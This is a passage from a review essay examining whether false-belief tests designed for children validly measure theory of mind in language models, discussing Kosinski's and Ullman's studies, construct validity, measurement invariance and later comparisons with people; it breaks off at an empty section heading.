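# Do psychological tests made for people measure the same thing in language models? The case of theory of mind

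## What false-belief tests measure in people, and what makes a test valid

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from them. People use it when they guess that a friend is waiting at the wrong entrance, or that a colleague has not yet heard some news. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term to psychology in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Much of the research since then has been on young children. *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes how they gradually progress from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs.

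More recently, researchers have given the same tests to large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed, based on such tests, that theory of mind had emerged in the newer models. Other researchers hold that nobody should use tests made for people on models at all. The dispute depends partly on what it means when a child passes, which is not fully settled even though the tests are famous.

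### Two stories about a mistaken belief

Most of the argument concerns the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something the reader knows to be untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. In replies to Premack and Woodruff, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others explained why the belief should be false, as *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) recounts. Suppose an animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees somebody looking for food. It can expect that person to go to the basket just from knowing where the chocolate is, without any notion of what the person believes. A correct prediction is evidence of an understanding of belief only when the belief differs from reality.

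Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into an experiment in 1983. In their test, now called the unexpected-transfer task, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where he will look for the chocolate. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story in 1985 for use with autistic children, and their version became the standard one. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally returns. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble, and the right answer is the basket. Experimenters usually add control questions, such as where the marble is now and where it was at the beginning, to exclude children who have lost track of the story.

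In Wimmer and Perner's experiment, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds, according to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Poor memory explained few of the four- to six-year-olds' errors, as they had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of those cases.

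The unexpected-contents task tests false belief without moving an object. An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is inside. The child says Smarties, and the experimenter opens the tube to show a pencil. The experimenter then asks what somebody who has not looked inside will think is in the tube, or what the child thought before it was opened. Three-year-olds tend to answer "a pencil" to both questions. Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer, in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), tested more mundane explanations for such errors, such as that the children forget the facts, do not know what one would normally expect, or misunderstand the question. The younger three-year-olds still had trouble when they remembered the facts and the experimenters had made the expectations and the question clearer.

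### Why a child's pass counts as evidence

With two places to choose from, a child who guesses is right half the time, so one child's correct answer proves very little. The evidence for the task comes from patterns across many children. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies comprising 591 experimental conditions. At 30 months, the youngest age with data, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time. Each further year multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.94, so at 56 months they were right 74.6% of the time.

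Children aged 41 months and younger did significantly worse than chance on false-belief tests because they kept naming the place where the object really was. If they had simply been confused, they would have answered correctly closer to half the time.

Wellman and colleagues also found no significant difference between tests that used a real person, a puppet, a doll or a picture as the character, or between questions about where the character would look and questions about what the character would think. Presenting the move as a deliberate trick nearly doubled the odds of a right answer, but the odds rose by about the same factor at every age, and children still went from mostly wrong to mostly right as they got older. A score that stays about the same when the props and wording change is more likely to reflect something about the child than one that depends on them.

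Children with better language skills also tend to do better on false-belief tests. In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) followed 258 children aged three to five over several months. They tested understanding of sentences such as "Miriam said that she baked the bread", which can be true even if the part after "that" is false. At the first testing, understanding of such sentences, vocabulary and the ability to suppress an impulsive answer all contributed to false-belief scores. By the last, understanding of the sentences was the main direct contributor. This may mean that grammar gives children a tool for thinking about beliefs, which is roughly de Villiers and de Villiers's view, or that the task is partly a language test. The second interpretation deserves some weight when the test-taker is a system trained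 on text. But language doesn't fully explain children's scores. *Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood*, a meta-analysis of 93 studies, found modest links between false-belief understanding and factors such as how much parents talk about mental states, and these held after allowing for children's verbal ability.

### Construct validity

Theory of mind, like extraversion, is a construct, an ability or trait that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from test scores. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test's scores as a measure of the construct it is named after. The idea comes from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026), they held that a construct gets its meaning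 from a "nomological network", the web of its expected relations to other constructs and to behaviour. Researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores fit that network. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has since proposed a stricter standard, under which the construct must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores.

Psychologists commonly sort the evidence into convergent, discriminant and predictive, and the false-belief task has a mixed record on all of them.

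Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Wellman and colleagues found nearly identical age curves for the transfer and contents tasks, so the two agree well on average. Wimmer and Perner also continued their stories with the character setting out to deceive a rival or inform a friend about the object's location. Children who had answered the belief question correctly also predicted the directions he would give correctly 85% of the time. But two tasks can be equally hard on average while different children pass each one. *Testing the stability of theory of mind* reports a correlation of only 0.28 between the location and contents tasks in one sample of four- and five-year-olds. A third measure, based on where children looked in anticipation, showed no clear relation to either task.

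Discriminant evidence requires that scores not follow some other ability too closely, and Bloom and German criticize the false-belief task most strongly on this point. In the false-photograph task, a child sees someone photograph a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. This task involves no beliefs, but three-year-olds fail it too. They also fail a task that uses two identical sets, each with a marble in a box, one of them hidden behind a screen. The experimenter moves the visible marble from its box to a basket, and when asked where the hidden marble is, the children answer with the location of the visible one. So a three-year-old's failure on the Sally and Anne task may reflect a general difficulty in setting aside what is in plain view. Older autistic children pass the photograph and screen tasks but fail the false-belief task. Bloom and German think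 this does suggest a specific problem with belief, though Gernsbacher and Yergeau dispute that such failures are specific to autism.

False-belief scores may partly reflect abilities other than theory of mind. *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2014) combined 102 studies of nearly 10,000 children and found a moderate link with executive function, the group of skills that includes working memory and impulse control. Early executive function predicted later false-belief scores, but early false-belief scores did not predict later executive function. *What is theory of mind?* (Navarro, 2022) cites research suggesting that theory-of-mind tasks do not measure a single ability and may be related to tests of general cognitive ability.

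Predictive evidence means that scores forecast what people do outside the test. For example, a child who passes should be better at adjusting to what a playmate doesn't know. Ornaghi, Pepe and Grazzani (2016), in *False-Belief Understanding and Language Ability*, report that earlier research linked false-belief understanding with understanding emotions and with a helpful attitude to others, although a correlation is weaker evidence than a forecast. Failing the test predicts behavior less well than passing it. Bloom and German cite an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds wanted a toy from a high shelf. They named the toy and pointed to it more often if their parent had been absent when it was put there. Almost all children of that age would fail the Sally–Anne story, yet these children were keeping track of what somebody else had seen.

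Bloom and German conclude that failing the task reveals little about a child's grasp of other minds, but that passing would still be informative; a chimpanzee that passed would be "big news". But even the value of passing is open to question. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), François Quesque and Yves Rossetti reviewed the classic tests and judged that most of them don't require the participant to represent another person's mental state. De Villiers and de Villiers mention that some theorists suspect infants of following a simple rule, that people go to where they last saw something. Following that rule also produces the right answer on the Sally-Anne test. Pretend play, teasing and everyday conversation provide a good deal of independent evidence that a child is using more than a rule, but someone who has only the test score lacks that evidence.

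### Right answers for the wrong reason

The best-known case of this problem is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of the horse's sight. Hans had been reacting to small movements that questioners unintentionally made when the taps reached the right number.

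The equivalent in a written test is a shortcut, a pattern in the wording or format that lets a test-taker answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) uses the horse's name for language models that rely on shortcuts. How much shortcuts matter depends on what is meant by having theory of mind, and *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes two standards. Behaviour matching requires only that a model's answers match people's, while computation matching also requires that the model reach those answers by the kind of process people use. Hans failed even the behavioural standard when Pfungst tested him in a wide enough range of situations.

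### Measurement invariance

Comparing scores between groups requires a further condition. Measurement invariance is the property that people or systems with the same level of a construct have the same expected scores, whatever group they belong to. In symbols:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

The bar means "given". If we already know a test-taker's ability, learning their group should not change our prediction of their score. The equation is slightly stronger than the definition in words because it covers the whole distribution of scores. The groups may still differ on average. For example, a test can be fair to both three-year-olds and five-year-olds even though the five-year-olds score higher.

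Invariance between children and language models would mean that a child and a model equally good at tracking beliefs have the same chance of passing the Sally–Anne test. This could break down because a capable model might fail because of a format that children find easy, or because a model without the ability might pass if its training text contained hundreds of similar stories. In either case, a score of 90% would not support the same conclusion about a model as about a group of seven-year-olds.

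Nobody can check the equation directly, since ability is the unobserved part. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the usual indirect method, which starts from a simple model of each answer:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on item i, ξ is the ability, αᵢ is the item's baseline, λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and εᵢ is noise. Researchers estimate α and λ in each group and compare them. If α were higher for language models, the item would be easier for them than for equally able children, perhaps because it closely follows a famous story. If λ were near zero for models, an item that measures belief tracking in children would not measure it in models. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only that λ be the same in both groups. Testing either condition takes many items and many test-takers from each group, so one model's score on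 a handful of stories cannot show whether it holds.

### How a model sits the test

A language model cannot point at a basket, and researchers have several substitutes. The most direct uses the fact that a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used passages ending in an unfinished sentence such as "John believes the book is in the…" and compared the probabilities of the two candidate words:

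log odds = ln P(first location) − ln P(new location)

A positive number means that the model favours the place where John left the book, which is correct if he was away when someone moved it. Each story also had a true-belief control, a minimally changed version in which the character's belief is correct. In John's case, he sees the move, so the number should be negative. The location mentioned first and the location mentioned last varied across passages, so a model that preferred the most recently mentioned place would have no overall advantage. Human participants completed the same kind of sentence.

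Some companies do not give outsiders these probabilities, so testers can instead offer lettered options, or ask an open question and grade the written reply. They can also tell the model to reason step by step before answering.

The choice of method affects the score. Shapira and colleagues compared methods on three OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, all since replaced, using 400 questions about people's motives and reactions from SocialIQa. The oldest model, text-davinci-003, got 55% when scored by probabilities, 60% with lettered options and 68% when it reasoned first. GPT-4's score instead fell from 79% with lettered options to 72% with reasoning. The differences were smaller, three or four points, on a set of computer-generated transfer stories.

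Shapira and colleagues accept that the most favourable method may reveal an ability that others miss, but they argue that a claim of theory of mind requires good performance with every method. Children would not always meet that standard. In *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, four- and five-year-olds performed at chance on the looking measure, although most children that age can say where Sally will look.

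## Kosinski's false-belief results and Ullman's altered stories

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave nine language models 40 false-belief stories, half of them unexpected-contents tasks and half unexpected-transfer tasks. Research assistants who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote new stories because the classic Smarties and Maxi stories might have been in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination.

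In one of Kosinski's false-belief tasks, a bag is full of popcorn but has a label reading "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, and she reads the label. The model had to continue three unfinished sentences, each in a fresh session, and only its first word counted. In the first sentence, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, which checked that the model had the facts right. The second was "She believes that the bag is full of". The third avoided the word "believes", since it might itself hint that Sam is wrong: Sam is delighted to have found the bag, because she loves eating… The best model of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, November 2022), gave "popcorn" a probability of 100% in the first sentence. In the other two it gave "chocolate" 99% and 82%.

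Each story also had a reversed version, in this case with chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn", and Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model got all six answers right. Davinci-003 solved 17 of the 20 contents tasks and all 20 transfer tasks, about 93% overall, and Kosinski compared this performance with that of nine-year-old children. Its predecessor from January 2022 solved 70%, and the smaller models solved almost none. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to build theory of mind into these systems, so he suggested that it may have emerged as a by-product of their improving language skills.

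He also checked for some simple shortcuts. When he shuffled the words of the popcorn story 10,000 times, davinci-003 got all three answers right in only 3% of cases, compared with 12.5% expected from random choice. So word counts alone are not enough to find the answers. But shuffling also destroys any phrase or sequence of events that a shortcut might depend on.

Another check used a transfer story. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves, and John comes back. Kosinski added an earlier passage in which Mark moves the cat while John is watching. After this passage, the model's probability that John would look in the basket fell to 10%. This is decent evidence that the model was not simply assuming that people look where they put things, though it comes from one story.

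### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the popcorn and cat stories in four ways each. The alterations are small, but they should change the answer for anyone who keeps track of what the characters know. He used the same model and nearly the same unfinished sentences. The table gives the probability of the answer he counted as wrong, which is "chocolate" in the popcorn story and the cat's first location in the cat story. The direct sentence mentions what the character believes or thinks, and the indirect sentence mentions what the character loves eating or where the character will look.

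| Alteration | Direct sentence | Indirect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
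| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The model favoured the wrong word in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the indirect sentence about the transparent bag. Ullman first reported an error there too, with the model preferring "chocolate" at 53%, but later traced it to an accidental double space in his text. Because a double space could change the model's answer, both sides' measurements may be less reliable.

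Some of the eight stories are less clear tests than others. If Sam cannot read, she has no way of knowing what is in the bag, so "popcorn" would not be right either, though nothing in the story justifies a 98% probability for "chocolate". The phone-call story keeps the original's last line, which says that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, even though Mark has told him. Ullman did not test the stories on people, who sometimes fail tasks in which a character's belief is true. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* (Pesch, Semenov and Carlson, 2020) describes findings that four- and five-year-olds fail some of these true-belief tasks. Psychologists disagree about whether the children fail because they don't fully understand belief or because they are reacting to an odd testing situation.

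The model's error on the last alteration is the hardest to excuse. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so working out what he thinks should be no harder than working out what John thinks. Ullman suggests that a model trained on many Sally–Anne stories might default to their pattern, in which people look for things where they are not.

Ullman argues, by analogy with multiplication, that one failure like this can outweigh many passes. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be wrong to average the results and conclude that the machine multiplies with 99% accuracy, because the failure suggests that it memorized a table and never learned a general method.

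### The revised study

Kosinski revised the paper several times and gave it a more cautious title. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published it in 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. This version covers 11 models and 40 tasks, each much longer than before. A task consists of one false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four. Each of these eight stories has two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model must get all 16 right to solve the task.

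The controls, like most of Ullman's changes, can detect a model that always assumes the character is mistaken. Such a model will pass the false-belief stories and fail every control.

GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75% of the tasks. Davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) solved 20%, and the smallest and oldest models solved none. For davinci-003, the model Ullman had tested, this was a steep fall from the 90% it scored in a later version of the preprint. The controls explain only part of the fall, although Kosinski attributes it to them. The score had already dropped to 60% after he corrected the false-belief stories on reviewers' advice, and the controls then lowered it to 20%. The model passed the false-belief part of 24 tasks but failed at least one control in 16 of them.

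GPT-4's score fell less, from 95% to 75%. The entire drop was in the transfer tasks, where its score fell from 100% to 60%, while its score on the contents tasks stayed at 90%. The model is dated March 2023 in one set of results and June 2023 in the other, so an update may have contributed to the drop.

### What 75% means on this scale

The scoring rule is strict. Someone flipping a coin for each prompt would solve a task with probability

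0.5¹⁶ = 1/65,536

and a model that got each prompt right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would solve

0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72

or 72% of the tasks. On the same assumption, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 98.2% of prompts answered correctly, and davinci-003's 20% to about 90.4%.

Errors on different prompts are probably not independent, because a model that misreads a story is likely to get several of its prompts wrong. Without assuming independence, a model that solves 30 tasks and fails 10 could have answered anywhere from 75% to 98.4% of the prompts correctly.

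The strict scoring is useful, though, because a model could answer most of the prompts correctly while ignoring beliefs altogether. A model that always named the real contents or location, as three-year-olds tend to, would get all eight factual prompts right, plus the six belief prompts in the true-belief stories. It would score 87.5% (14 out of 16) by prompts but zero by tasks, and the zero better reflects its failure to track beliefs.

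The PNAS paper describes 75% as matching six-year-olds in past studies, but those children did not take this test. Their percentages are shares of correct answers to single questions or small sets of questions. If answers were independent, a child with a 75% chance on each question would answer all 16 questions in a task correctly about 1% of the time. Real children are more consistent than that, but it is unknown how many of the 40 tasks a six-year-old would solve.

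Researchers also treat mistakes by children and models differently. They exclude children who miss the control questions. *The medium helps the message*, a study of how the ease of hearing speech affects which statements children accept, excluded nine for this reason. A model that gets a factual prompt wrong stays in the sample but gets no credit for that task.

The age matched to a given score is also uncertain. The first preprint took its figures for children from a single 2012 study, in which 70% was the level of a seven-year-old. A later version used the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, and the same 70% became the level of a six-year-old. Yet children in that meta-analysis reached about 75% well before their fifth birthday. *The medium helps the message* likewise reports 57.4% at age four and 83.8% at five. If the percentages were comparable, 75% would therefore suggest a child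 between four and five. The models' test was much stricter, so that age might well be too low. Kosinski adds that the models did not have the puppets and pictures that help children. I would drop the ages and say that GPT-4 solved 30 of 40 tasks under a strict scoring rule.

### Does a correlation of .98 point to one ability?

Models that did well on the contents tasks also did well on the transfer tasks, with a correlation of .98. Kosinski takes this as a sign that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, drives both scores, rather than two task-specific skills.

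The correlation runs across 11 models, from GPT-1 (2018), which solved no tasks, to GPT-4. Almost everything about language models improved together over that range. Arithmetic or translation scores would probably also correlate strongly with false-belief scores, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged two to twelve. A better test of whether the two tasks draw on one specific ability would compare models of similar general competence that differ in how well they track beliefs. In a sample of four- and five-year-olds, a much narrower range, the two tasks correlated only weakly.

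A shared shortcut would produce the same correlation. If larger models were better at picking up the typical plot of a false-belief story, both scores would rise with size.

GPT-4's results also fit the single-factor account rather loosely. It solved 18 of 20 contents tasks but 12 of 20 transfer tasks, whereas children find the two about equally hard. With so few tasks, some of that gap may be chance, and a single ability can still produce different scores if one type of task is harder. But a correlation does not show such a gap, because it reflects whether the models' scores have a similar order and spacing on both types of task.

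### How much a failure proves

In the revised paper, Kosinski makes three replies to Ullman. The first is that eight alterations of two stories, out of 40, cannot show how often a model fails. This is correct, and Ullman says he did not list every case he tried. He chose not to build a large set because later models could train on it and pass without anyone knowing what they had learned. But Kosinski's own controls support Ullman, since davinci-003, the model Ullman tested, failed a control in two-thirds of the tasks whose false-belief part it had passed. Larger studies have since tested altered stories.

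Kosinski's second reply is that failures cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. That is also true, as it is for children who fail the task. But the disagreement is about how davinci-003 solved the stories it got right. The altered stories help because tracking beliefs and using the suspected shortcut lead to different answers. When a model gives the shortcut's answer, its earlier passes become weaker evidence that it tracks beliefs, though it may still have some unreliable ability to do so.

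Ullman also thinks the burden of proof should lie with those who claim that a model has theory of mind. People see faces in clouds and intentions in the wind, so they are likely to accept such claims too easily.

The third reply is that a model may fail for a reason unrelated to theory of mind. Kosinski recalls an intelligence-test item that underprivileged children got wrong because they did not know what a regatta was. Similarly, davinci-003 might not understand transparency. This is a fair worry about any single item, and Ullman concedes that the cat-on-the-box errors may reflect poor understanding of the scene, but it is less convincing for the set as a whole. Not understanding transparency cannot explain the errors about the label Sam wrote herself, or about Mark and the cat he had moved. Each failure could have its own explanation, but all the errors favour the answer that would have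 been right in the original story.

For davinci-003, Ullman's interpretation fits the results better. But a model that always assumes the character is mistaken could not have solved any of the 30 tasks that GPT-4 solved. If GPT-4 used a shortcut, it must have been a subtler one. Kosinski accepts that memory and unknown language patterns probably explain some of the correct answers, and argues that tracking the characters' mental states may explain others. He also argues that anyone who rejects this conclusion must doubt the tests' validity for people.

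### The 2025 letter in PNAS

Pang, Pang and colleagues replied to Kosinski's published study in a July 2025 letter, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They start from Morgan's Canon, a long-standing rule of thumb in animal research that behaviour should be explained by simpler mental processes where possible. They write that Kosinski's controls exclude simple rules as an explanation, but not associative learning, in which a system learns which patterns go together. The people who wrote the training texts and rated the models' answers all had theory of mind, so a model might pass by reproducing patterns from those texts and ratings.

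They also think developers probably trained or engineered newer models explicitly to solve such tasks, because scores jumped suddenly. This is the weakest part of the letter, since the jump may be largely a product of the scoring. Under the 16-prompt rule, if errors are independent, a rise from about 90% to 98% of prompts correct would raise the task score from 20% to 75%.

One test the letter proposes is to make the container transparent. If a model still inferred a false belief, that would be a sign of explicit training. Davinci-003 had already made this error in Ullman's study, but ordinary exposure to many Sally–Anne stories could also cause it. The letter also proposes a more promising test, which is to write tasks whose whole pattern differs from those in the literature, instead of putting new characters and objects into the old plot. All 40 of Kosinski's tasks follow the two classic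 plots.

Pang and colleagues ask for converging evidence from different kinds of test before anyone attributes theory of mind to language models. They ran no experiments, and they do not claim that the models cannot have it. Kosinski appears not to have published a reply, but he had already addressed part of their letter in his paper. He writes that exposure to similar stories is "inevitable and central to our argument", because children also seem to develop theory of mind through stories and situations in which people's mental states differ. Learning from patterns is therefore compatible with theory of mind, but this argument doesn't show which patterns GPT-4 had learned.

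## Larger studies: altered stories, human comparisons and model internals

Studies after Kosinski's and Ullman's used more stories and more models, and some gave people the same tests. Others checked whether a model's answers were consistent with each other, and some changed the model's internal states while it answered.

### Altered stories at scale

In a study first posted in 2023, Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks. The best model answered 96% of questions correctly on a task in which shapes such as triangles and circles behave like people. No model did well on faux pas, which are remarks the speaker would not have made with full knowledge, such as telling your hosts that you like every cake except apple pie without knowing they have just baked one. GPT-4 (March 2023) answered 74% of the questions about such stories correctly, but it answered every question correctly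 for only 27% of the stories. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 55% on questions and 30% on whole stories.

They also built a set of 183 items from Kosinski's stories, made up of the originals, true-belief controls for the unexpected-contents tasks, and up to four altered versions of each story, based on Ullman's changes. On the original transfer stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. It still got 83.3% when a trustworthy person had told the character about the move. It got 0% when the containers were transparent, or when the object was on them instead of in them.

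Guessing would have been right about half the time, so GPT-4 was consistently giving the answer that fitted the original story. Text-davinci-002, a model from 2022, scored 67% with transparent containers and 71% with the object on top, but it may not have understood these stories any better than GPT-4. It did worse than GPT-4 on the original stories, so it may have named the object's real location more often, which is the right answer in these two alterations.

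Shapira and colleagues suggest several explanations. The models may have learned the Sally–Anne plot as a shortcut, as Ullman suggested. They may also be biased towards surprising endings, because people rarely write about what is obvious or dull, such as a character believing what she can plainly see. Finally, training chatbots to be helpful may lead them to treat every detail as relevant, even a label that the character cannot read.

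The surprise explanation does not by itself explain why most of the models did well on the true-belief controls, whose endings are just as unsurprising. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to another bias, towards whatever the story mentions last. But two opposing biases could explain almost any pattern of scores, so each would need its own test.

Like Kosinski, they allow that some failures may reflect missing physical knowledge, such as what transparency does, which a blind baby presumably wouldn't know either. But the models also struggled with transfer stories that require no such knowledge and differ from the classic plot in simple ways, such as leaving out or repeating information. Excluding questions about what one character thinks another believes, GPT-4 scored 52% on these stories, compared with 87% on Kosinski's.

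### Why transparent containers cause trouble

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, investigated what GPT-4 was missing. They took 14 unexpected-contents stories with a transparent container and made one small change at a time. Each change spelled out a step that a human reader would take for granted. The table shows how often GPT-4 (June 2023) answered correctly in 20 attempts per story.

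| Change to the story | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so vocabulary was probably not the problem. Adding that the character looked at the container doubled GPT-4's score, and adding that she recognized the contents raised it to 90%. GPT-4 apparently was not inferring that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what is in it. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the last change, so it must have been missing something else.

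Pi and colleagues point out that their versions are no closer to Kosinski's originals than the earlier altered stories were. Greater similarity to familiar stories therefore cannot easily explain the improvement, and GPT-4 must have been doing more than matching superficial patterns. But the step from seeing to knowing is arguably part of theory of mind, and a reader with a robust grasp of other minds should make it without being told. The last change, which states that she recognizes the contents, also leaves little to infer about what she believes.

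### The same alterations with models from 2025

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. They wrote new stories based on the same principles as Ullman's, because his might have been in the training data. Their results cover seven of his eight alterations, with two questions on each.

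On five of the seven, Claude earned full marks, DeepSeek R1 and grok-3-mini each scored 90%, and GPT-5 scored 85%. With its reasoning switched off, Claude scored only 70%. In one story it got wrong, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself, and Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. Claude corrected itself when asked why, and de Haan and colleagues gave half marks for such corrections.

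Nearly every model failed the other two alterations. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Every model scored zero on this story. Claude's response described it as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was supposed to be in plain view when he returned. The other alteration, judging by the numbering, seems to be the story with transparent containers. GPT-5 received half marks on it, and the other models scored zero.

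These appear to be the same two changes on which GPT-4 scored 0% in 2023. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. A memorized plot would explain Claude's answer at least as well, though a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The evidence is also limited, with only one new story per alteration and no human scores. Some people might say Adu would go to the chest first out of habit.

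This seems to be the only published test of Ullman's alterations on models from 2025, and none seems to cover models from 2026. GPT-5 made almost no errors on a less unusual false-belief task, reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the character should expect the object to be. After the containers were moved, the older GPT-4o sometimes chose the one that now stood where the correct container had been.

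### Comparisons with people

The best-known comparison is *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues. GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), did better than people on irony and other non-literal language. It did badly on faux pas. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether the speaker had known the fact that made the remark awkward, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not say. In a follow-up, they asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, and it answered correctly. GPT-4 could therefore work out what the speaker knew, and its low score came from caution about committing to an answer.

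The same caution may have lowered GPT-4's faux pas score in the study by Shapira and colleagues, who say that developers train newer models to hedge.

According to Pi and colleagues, Strachan and colleagues also found that people did relatively badly on the unexpected-contents task when the container was transparent. This alteration is evidently less trivial than Ullman's title suggests. Without human scores on the same altered stories, it is hard to tell how much of a model's failure is specific to models.

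Trott and colleagues have human scores for every story they used. They gave 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 192 passages made from 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. Each of 613 people completed one passage. Fourteen of the models were sensitive to what the character knew: their preference between the two locations shifted reliably depending on whether the character was present when the object was moved. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. The average across all 41 models was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the other 27 models may also have been sensitive, but too weakly to detect with only 12 scenarios.

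Larger models did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, but none was as sensitive as people are to what the character knew.

People and models were more alike in how they responded to the word "thinks". Both were more likely to choose the object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the…" than after "John looks for the book in the…". People often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong, so the word itself may be a sign that John is mistaken. The size of the effect in people was in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language could in principle explain people's response to the word, but do not fully explain their sensitivity to what John knows.

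The sample leaves out closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were the most capable models at the time. Trott and colleagues think these would plausibly do better. The 74.5% result therefore applies to fairly small open models, the largest of which had about 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training).

### Whether the answers fit together

Someone who understands how desires lead to actions can reason in both directions. If you know that Jason likes apples, you can predict which container he will open, and if you see him open it, you can guess what he likes. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o (May 2024) had one consistent model of how desires lead to actions, even if it differed from the human one.

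In the first setting, a character stands next to a box, about 50 steps from a basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open for all 243 combinations of the actual contents, his beliefs about them and his tastes. Its predictions best matched a rule-based model of human reasoning that combines beliefs, desires and effort.

Muchovej and colleagues then turned every case into an equivalent one set at a film festival. Film genres replaced fruit, and films starting in 5 or 90 minutes replaced the near and far containers. If GPT-4o applied the same principles in both settings, its predictions should have matched closely, but they correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred beliefs and desires from actions, its answers correlated between the settings at 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

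GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each setting. Muchovej and colleagues checked whether the model would predict an action from the beliefs and desires it had inferred from that same action. It did not do so reliably.

This last result is the most damaging, because it compares GPT-4o only with itself. But the comparison between settings assumes that waiting an extra 85 minutes is like walking 50 steps, and people may not see it that way. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules that imitate human reasoning, and did not report how consistent real people would be across the two settings. They expect other models to have the same problem, but tested only GPT-4o.

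### Using a prediction

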